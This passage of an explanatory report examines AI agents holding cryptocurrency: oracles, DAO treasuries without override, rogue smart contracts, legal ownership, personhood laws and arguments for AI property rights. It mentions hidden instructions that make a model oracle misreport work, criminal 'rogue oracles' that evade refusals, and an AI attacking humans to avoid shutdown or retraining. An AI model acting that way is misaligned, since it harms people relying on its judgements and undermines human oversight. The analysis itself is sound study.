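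Somebody has to choose the criteria and weights for this method, even though the paper calls it "unbiased". Suppose a proposal needs at least 6 out of 10 to pass, and the agents give it 9 for usefulness and 3 for affordability. It passes with a 6 if the two count equally, but fails with a 5.4 if affordability counts for 60 per cent. Anyone who can change the weights can decide close cases without changing the agents.

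*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes "Agentic DAOs" through which many agents would govern themselves. Xu argues that humans could not supervise millions of agents individually, and that because an agent cannot be sued, smart contracts can settle agents' agreements instead. In one example, agents buy electricity and a contract pays according to how much they used. But the contract cannot read an electricity meter, so the payment depends on whoever reports the reading.

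### How outside information reaches a treasury

A smart contract can use only information that is already on its blockchain. An oracle is a service that puts outside information there, such as the price of ether, the result of an election or a language model's answer to a question. For example, a DAO's contract could pay a software company $500,000 once an oracle reports that the work is finished.

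1. When developers write the contract, they choose an oracle service and specify what it should report. The contract stores the addresses or keys that it will accept reports from.
2. When the report is due, several computers run by the service each fetch the information, or ask a model to assess the evidence.
3. The computers sign their answers, and the service combines them, perhaps by majority or by taking the middle value.
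4. Somebody submits the result in a transaction. The contract checks the signatures against its stored list.
5. If the result is "finished", the contract pays. It has no means of inspecting the work.

Using several computers protects against a few that report false data. If seven report the price of ether, and two report $1 while the rest report about $2,000, the middle value is still about $2,000. If the operators of four collude, they can set the middle value. Using several computers also offers little protection if they all rely on the same website. Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show where data came from, but not that the source was right.

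The oracle in this example has no key to the treasury and cannot send the money to itself. But it can release the $500,000 by falsely reporting that the work is finished, and the software company could profit from paying a large bribe for that report. The oracle can also hold up the payment indefinitely by reporting nothing. A DAO can reduce this risk by letting its members switch oracles, but whoever controls the switch can then choose an oracle that gives the answer they want.

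An honest mistake can cause a loss. Xia and colleagues cite Moonwell, a lending service run by smart contracts, which lost $1.78 million because of a misconfigured oracle. Such services use the prices an oracle supplies to decide how much people may borrow and when to sell their collateral. If a contract values a $2,000 token at $1, it may let somebody take the token by paying off a tiny debt. A proposed code change to the affected part of Moonwell listed an AI tool as a co-author, but Moonwell did not blame AI-generated code in its official report.

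### Using a language model as the oracle

A language model could let a smart contract act on information that isn't a simple number. For instance, the model could read a police report before the contract pays an insurance claim, or decide whether a contractor had delivered what a DAO ordered.

Allen and colleagues cite two tests on questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. In the first, by the oracle company Chainlink Labs, GPT-4o answered 89.3 per cent of 1,660 questions correctly. In the second, a bot from UMA, whose oracle settles bets on Polymarket, managed 75 per cent, partly because many of its answers came before the deadline. Human answers to UMA's oracle were right 98.2 per cent of the time. (Juels, one of the survey's editors, is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs.)

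GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones would probably do better. The type of question also matters. GPT-4o got 99.7 per cent of sports results right, but language models had trouble with questions such as how often Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally. Judging whether a contractor did a good job is probably more like the rally question, since there may be no official answer to look up.

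UMA deals with errors by giving anyone 48 hours to challenge an answer. If a dispute continues, holders of UMA's token vote on it. People therefore decide disputed answers, and a DAO that relies on UMA also depends on how another group votes.

The treasury also needs evidence that the oracle's answer came from the agreed model. A TEE attestation can provide some evidence if the hardware is sound. A mathematical proof would avoid relying on hardware, but Allen and colleagues report that proving one run of a network with about 18 million parameters took around a minute on a powerful server. Truth Terminal's model had 70 billion parameters, nearly 4,000 times as many.

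A third method accepts an answer unless someone disputes it. Both sides deposit money and record each step of their calculation. If there is a dispute, the contract compares their results at the halfway point. If the results match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Repeating this comparison can narrow a billion steps to one in about 30 rounds. The contract then checks that step and penalizes whoever was wrong. Ethereum-based networks such as Arbitrum use this method for ordinary transactions. It is harder to apply to AI models because keeping the necessary records takes a lot of computing resources, and two computers running the same model correctly may round numbers differently.

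None of these methods shows that the answer is correct. A contractor could hide an instruction in the files it delivers, and the right model, running exactly as agreed, might then report that unfinished work is complete.

### "Rogue smart contracts"

Allen and colleagues warn that a contract with access to an AI's judgement could also pay for crimes. In their example, a "rogue smart contract" offers a reward for vandalizing the Washington Monument. A would-be vandal first records a sealed description of a distinctive detail, such as a red balloon, which nobody can read or alter. After the vandalism, the vandal reveals the detail, and a language model checks whether it appears in news reports. If it does, the contract pays. The person offering the reward and the person collecting it don't have to trust each other or even know who the other is.

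The survey presents this as a future risk. The contract can already hold the money and keep the description sealed, but it needs an oracle to interpret the news. An oracle company could have its model refuse requests that seem to serve a crime. A question about a red balloon looks harmless by itself, so the model might have to see the contract's code to recognize the purpose. To get around such refusals, criminals would need what the survey calls a "rogue oracle", a service that answers such questions reliably and that nobody can shut down. They would also need to hide where the reward came from and where it went, since investigators can trace payments and issuers can freeze stablecoins.

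The model's errors would be a problem for criminals too, because somebody might collect the reward by getting a false story published. The person who offered it could not easily go to the police without incriminating themselves.

### A treasury with no override

A DAO's developers could remove the council, the multisig and the upgrade key, and let a contract pay whenever a particular model approves. Nobody in the organization could then cancel a payment or correct the rules. Mistakes would be permanent unless the whole network were changed, as Ethereum was in 2016.

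Even a very accurate model would make some mistakes. If it were right 99.7 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would have about a 26 per cent chance of making at least one wrong decision in 100 payments. A payment limit would keep one error from emptying the treasury, but if someone found a way to fool the model, nobody could pause the contract while looking for a fix.

The oracle would also have power over the money. If the company that supplies the model withdrew it, the contract would wait forever for approval, and no one could spend the treasury. The developers could plan for this with a rule that returns the money to token-holders after 90 days without an answer. But then anyone who could block the oracle's answers for 90 days could close the organization.

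If only the agent's own address could spend from the treasury, the organization would not need the oracle, but anyone who could read the agent's key would control the treasury.

A treasury contract that pays $10,000 a month to a fixed address needs neither an oracle nor an AI agent. Anyone can send the transaction that triggers a payment, but the money always goes to that address. The contract could run for years without human control, but no AI would be running it. If the recipient lost the key, the contract would keep sending money there until the treasury was empty.

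## Who owns the assets in law, and can a court reach them?

An AI agent cannot own cryptocurrency under current law, even if no human can read its private key. Any owner must be a person or an organization, though it may take a lawsuit to establish which one. A court can order people and companies to hand the assets over, but without the key it cannot transfer the assets itself. Some scholars argue that AI systems should have property rights, partly to protect humans.

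### Control, possession and ownership

Control is the practical ability to move an asset, while ownership is a right to it that courts will enforce. A thief who copies the private key to someone's ether controls the ether but does not own it. Legal possession differs from both. Someone who borrows a car possesses it without owning it, and the law protects her against a stranger who takes it.

English law traditionally recognized only two kinds of personal property: things in possession, which are tangible things such as a car, and things in action, which are rights enforceable in court, such as a debt. A bitcoin is neither, and because it is intangible, nobody can possess it in the legal sense. UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025) provides that being neither does not by itself stop something from being property. The act took effect on 2 December 2025 in England,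 Wales and Northern Ireland. It leaves the courts to decide what belongs in this third category and what rights come with it, as the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* explains. The act does not change who can own property.

Control of a digital asset matters in law much as possession of a car does. Mayer Brown's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) describes non-binding guidance for judges on who has control. DLA Piper's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) Report on Control of Digital Assets* (2026) explains how the guidance compares digital assets with a bank account. Knowing the password to another person's account does not give someone genuine control, because the bank still owes its customer the money even if somebody deletes the entry. A private key, however, lets its holder move the asset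 whatever a court decides.

An owner who loses control of cryptocurrency may have trouble choosing a legal claim. In *Ping Fai Yuen v Fun Yung Li* (2026), the English High Court struck out a claim for conversion, the usual claim against someone who takes another person's goods, because conversion covers only tangible things. DLA Piper lists unjust enrichment and breach of confidence among the remaining options.

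### The control test in Article 12

In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code is a model law that states adopt, sometimes with changes. Its Article 12 covers cryptocurrency and similar assets. Under the version in Delaware Code's *Controllable Electronic Records*, a person has control if the system gives them:

1. the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of the asset;
2. the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit;
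3. the exclusive power to transfer control; and
4. a ready way to identify themselves as having these powers, such as a cryptographic key.

This test resembles the first two conditions of possession used so far, the ability to spend an asset and to exclude others. It does not require the holder to withstand a freeze, because a power can be exclusive even if the system limits how the asset is used or can cause a loss of control.

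Under Article 12, two people can also share an "exclusive" power. If a wallet pays only when both a user and a wallet company sign, the user can still have control. She does not have control if the company can pay without her but she cannot pay without the company. Article 12 also presumes that a person with the second and third powers has them exclusively. This helps an honest key-holder, who could never prove that no other copy of the key exists.

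An AI agent cannot have control of ether under Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code because it is not a person, which the code defines as a human, a company or another legal entity. If the agent's key is in a trusted execution environment (TEE) and the developer cannot use the key, the developer may not have control either. Someone can still own the ether, because Article 12 mostly leaves it to other laws to determine who acquires rights in it.

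The law does settle who keeps ether that was obtained by fraud and then resold. Suppose a stranger tricks an agent into sending him 10 ether, then sells it to a buyer who pays in good faith and knows of no other claim. If the buyer obtains control of the ether, she keeps it free of the former owner's claim, and the former owner has to pursue the stranger instead. An agent's operator who was slow to sue might be unable to get the same ether back, even with the buyer's name and address. Someone who receives ether as a gift does not have this protection, because they gave nothing for it.

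### Who could claim an agent's assets?

Ownership requires legal personality, the capacity to have rights and duties and to take part in lawsuits. Companies have it by statute. Qu and colleagues observe that legal systems do not recognize AI software as a legal person, and usually hold its developers, deployers or operators liable for what it does.

Suppose an agent with a sealed key holds 100 ether. Its operator deposited 30, it earned 20 by selling reports, and strangers gave it 50. Several parties might claim some of this:

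| Claimant | Possible basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The deposit was the operator's money, and the agent was providing the operator's service | Nobody may be operating the agent any longer |
| Donor | The gift failed because the agent could not own it | The donor may have meant to benefit the operator |
| Developer | A contract promises a share of the earnings | Writing the software does not by itself give a right to the money |
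| Trustee | A trust document gives the trustee title | Somebody with title must first have put the assets in trust |
| Creditor or victim | The operator owes a debt, or the ether was stolen | The claimant has to link the debt or theft to these assets |
| State | The ether is the proceeds of crime, or unclaimed property | The state needs legal grounds and still lacks the key |

The operator has a strong claim to the 30 ether and probably to the 20, much as the owner of a vending machine owns the coins inside it. Ownership of the 50 ether from strangers is less clear. A court might treat them as gifts to whoever ran the agent, or hold that they still belong to the donors. If a donor wrote "for the AI" in a message, it would be easier to argue that the ether is still hers, but a court might also infer that she never expected it back.

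### State laws that deny AI personhood

Several US states have explicitly excluded AI from legal personhood. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* identifies Idaho's 2022 law as the first. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have passed or considered such laws. It lists Tennessee's bill as pending, but FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025) records that the companion bill had already become law. The other bills it lists as pending, in Missouri, South Carolina and Washington, may also have changed status.

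| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects | Law since July 2022 |
| North Dakota | Denies AI personhood | Law since 2023 |
| Utah | Denies personhood to AI, land, weather and plants, among others | Law since 2024, with a court challenge pending in June 2026 |
| Tennessee | Excludes AI, software and machines from the word "person" | Law since April 2026 |
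| Ohio, HB 469 | Denies AI personhood and property | Sent to a House committee in October 2025 |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Denies AI personhood | Passed the House 94 to 2, then apparently stalled |
| Kentucky | Would deny AI personhood and stop people using AI as a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September 2026 |

LegiList's *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action on the Oklahoma bill after 21 April. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the sponsor, Cody Maynard, hoped to revive some of his AI proposals. James (2026) describes the Kentucky proposal in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

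Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* (2025) deals with property most directly. It would bar AI systems from owning or controlling digital assets, and assign their assets to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The developer, deployer and operator may be three different people, and the bill gives none of them priority. It also would not help whoever owned the assets sign a transaction to move them.

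Maynard argued that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. He also wanted to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. The Regulatory Review accepts that concern but objects that the laws denying AI personhood have no expiry date or procedure for scientific review. It cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI will have some form of inner experience within a decade. That uncertainty matters much less for property than for an AI's moral status, because companies own assets without any inner experience, and a legislature could let an AI do the same for purely practical reasons.

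### Trusts, associations and companies without members

Developers can instead have a legal entity own the assets and follow the agent's instructions, as Andy Ayrey hoped to do for Truth Terminal. In a trust, a trustee holds legal title and must use the assets as the trust document directs. The beneficiary is normally a person, but US states allow trusts for pets and for some other purposes, so a trust to keep an agent running may be possible. The trustee would still be a person or company that a court could replace or order to pay.

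A Wyoming law that took effect in July 2024 created the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association, or DUNA, mainly for DAOs. A DUNA can own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and it can use smart contracts to govern itself. It needs at least 100 members, each of them a legal person. An agent could recommend or even choose the association's payments, but it would be acting for an organization of humans and companies.

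Shawn Bayern, a law professor, went further in his 2014 article *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. He argued that a limited liability company (LLC) could come under an AI's control in four steps:

1. A person creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to do whatever the AI decides.
3. She transfers the assets to the company.
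4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The company would own the assets, the AI would still own nothing, and no human would have a right to direct the company. Under many state laws, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement can override this rule.

Matthew Scherer disputes this reading of the statutes in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). Legislatures wrote them for companies with members, and a judge may refuse to let a drafting gap produce a company that answers to nobody. Lynn LoPucki, in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), thinks such companies are possible and warns that criminals could use them. He doubts states would stop such companies, because they compete for the fees companies pay. Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI as a manager or officer, but Bayern's version might avoid that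 rule because the AI gets its influence from the agreement, not from an appointment.

There is no publicly documented case of an AI controlling a company in this way. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) claims that companies have appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives. Even if this is true, a chief executive does not own the company's assets and can be dismissed by the board. A memberless company might also be less independent than it looks, because it would have a registered name and address. A victim would know whom to sue, and a court could appoint someone to take over running the company.

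### Van Loon and contracts that nobody owns

In 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hide the link between the address that deposits cryptocurrency and the address that withdraws it, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a US appeals court, decided the case, *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, in November 2024. The decision is sometimes taken to mean that autonomous software is beyond the government's reach.

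The sanctions law lets the government block "property" in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's immutable contracts were not property because nobody could own them. Its developers had given up the power to change the contracts, so nobody could remove them or stop anyone, including the North Koreans, from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

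The court ruled on the contracts' code, not on the ether that people sent through it. Ether in an agent's wallet differs from that code because whoever has the key can transfer it and keep others from using it. The decision therefore does not suggest that the ether has no owner or that a court could not order someone to return it. The decision also does not protect an agent whose program someone can still upgrade.

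Under the decision, the Treasury might be unable to sanction an immutable contract that an agent published, such as the pyramid scheme that Marino and Juels imagine. Prosecutors could still charge anyone who had helped to run the fraud. The sanctions law also would not cover the ether in the agent's wallet if no foreign country or national had an interest in it, a point the court did not consider. The decision interprets one statute and binds only the federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

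### Who operates an agent that nobody directs?

US rules on moving other people's money also depend on finding a responsible person. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) made the main distinction in 2013. According to Allen and colleagues, "users" include ordinary holders of cryptocurrency and miners who spend what they mined, while "exchangers" and "administrators" are money transmitters. Money transmitters must register with FinCEN and take steps against money laundering.

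If an agent spends $100 of its operator's stablecoins on data, the operator is a user. If the agent runs a business that accepts $100 in one cryptocurrency from a customer and returns $98 in another, it is acting as an exchanger. FinCEN's 2019 guidance applies the same rules to programs that run on a blockchain, and concludes that the duties may fall on the program, its owners or operators, or both. Because a program cannot register itself or be imprisoned, in practice the authorities need a human or a company to hold responsible.

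The Tornado Cash prosecutions show how authorities might look for a person to hold responsible. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the founders, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. The jury could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions, which left prosecutors free to seek a second trial on those charges. Prosecutors had pointed to the website and other services that the founders ran around the immutable contracts. They had dropped the allegation that Storm failed to register with FinCEN and relied instead on the claim that he helped to transmit money he knew came from crime. Storm asked the judge in September 2025 to overturn the verdict.

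A Dutch court had already sentenced another developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024. The court did not accept the software's automatic operation as an excuse, because its makers had designed it to work that way. Pertsev appealed. A third founder, Roman Semenov, faces US charges but has not stood trial.

US policy has since become more lenient. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He added that prosecutors would not bring new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on if the software was truly decentralized, did no more than automate transactions between users, and gave no third party control of their assets. A future administration could reverse this policy. The policy is also a poor fit for an agent that takes customers' money into its own wallet,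 because the agent then controls that money.

The US criminal statute covers anyone who knowingly "conducts, controls, manages, supervises, directs, or owns" an unlicensed money transmitting business. Courts have not settled how broadly these verbs apply. For an agent that nobody instructs, prosecutors might consider charging the person who launched it, whoever pays its host, whoever can approve upgrades, or whoever receives its profits. The last three have a continuing connection to the agent that prosecutors could use as evidence. Someone who released the agent years ago and kept no access or income would be harder to charge, especially if the agent began transmitting money only later.

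### How a court order works without the key

If a court finds that the 100 ether in the earlier example belongs to a fraud victim, the judge can order people to act and penalize them if they refuse, but she cannot change the balance on Ethereum.

A judge might first order the operator to disclose who has keys and to leave the assets where they are. DLA Piper notes that such orders often depend on who controls the wallet. If the operator has a spare key, the judge can order him to transfer the ether. If he refuses, she can fine or jail him for contempt of court.

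If the operator has no key, other people may still be able to help. Whoever approves upgrades could install a version of the agent's program that pays the victim. The host could preserve the machine while experts look for a way to recover the key, but an order to switch the machine off could put the ether out of reach. If the agent held stablecoins instead of ether, the issuer could freeze them. The judge could also award damages, which the victim could collect from the operator's house or bank account without touching the ether.

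US courts do not jail people for failing to do something impossible, but they are sceptical of people who made it impossible themselves. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), a couple claimed they could not bring back money from a trust in the Cook Islands. A federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding against them because they had not proved the money was out of their control. A developer who sealed a key shortly before a lawsuit would probably face similar doubts. An attestation could support his claim that he cannot read the key, but researchers showed in 2025 how to forge one, which makes it weaker evidence.

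Court orders are weakest when nobody can identify a responsible person. Mayer Brown notes that systems designed for privacy can limit what a claimant can prove without the controller's cooperation. If the operator is anonymous, the host is unknown and the asset is ether, the victim may recover nothing even after winning the case.

### Should AI systems have property rights?

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that future AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue those who harm them. The paper is about highly capable systems whose goals conflict with ours. If such a system expects humans to turn it off or retrain it whenever they like, it has a reason to act against them first, and humans have a similar reason to act against it.

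Some invented numbers illustrate the problem. In each pair, the first number is what humans get and the second is what the AI gets:

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with 1. Now suppose humans and the AI can trade as long as neither attacks, and trade is worth an extra 4 to each. Peace then gives each side 7, more than the 5 from a surprise attack. But an AI cannot benefit much from trade if humans can take back whatever they pay it, so Salib and Goldstein want courts to enforce its property rights and contracts. They think a promise never to switch the AI off would be less credible, since humans would gain little by keeping that promise.

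Trade makes peace stable in this example but does not guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack than to do nothing. Property could also make an attack more rewarding. If the AI's savings raised the payoff of a surprise attack from 5 to 8, attacking would again beat the 7 it gets from peace. The benefits of trade might also disappear once the AI could do everything it needed more cheaply than humans could. Salib and Goldstein's argument is therefore most persuasive for systems powerful enough to be dangerous but still in need of something humans provide.

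Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a different objection in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017), warning that people could use a legally independent AI to avoid responsibility for harm. A company might give a risky agent $1,000 and legal personality, then tell the victims to sue the agent. Qu and colleagues share this concern and suggest a limited form of personality. The agent could be sued and would have to carry insurance or post a bond, while the people who enabled or profited from it would remain liable.

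The proposal also relies on courts being able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, which they couldn't do if the agent kept bitcoin under a sealed key. A bond held by an insurance company would avoid this problem. An AI with property rights could also have an ordinary bank account, which a court can reach by ordering the bank to pay. Giving an AI legal ownership could therefore make its money easier to take back than if it relied on a sealed key.
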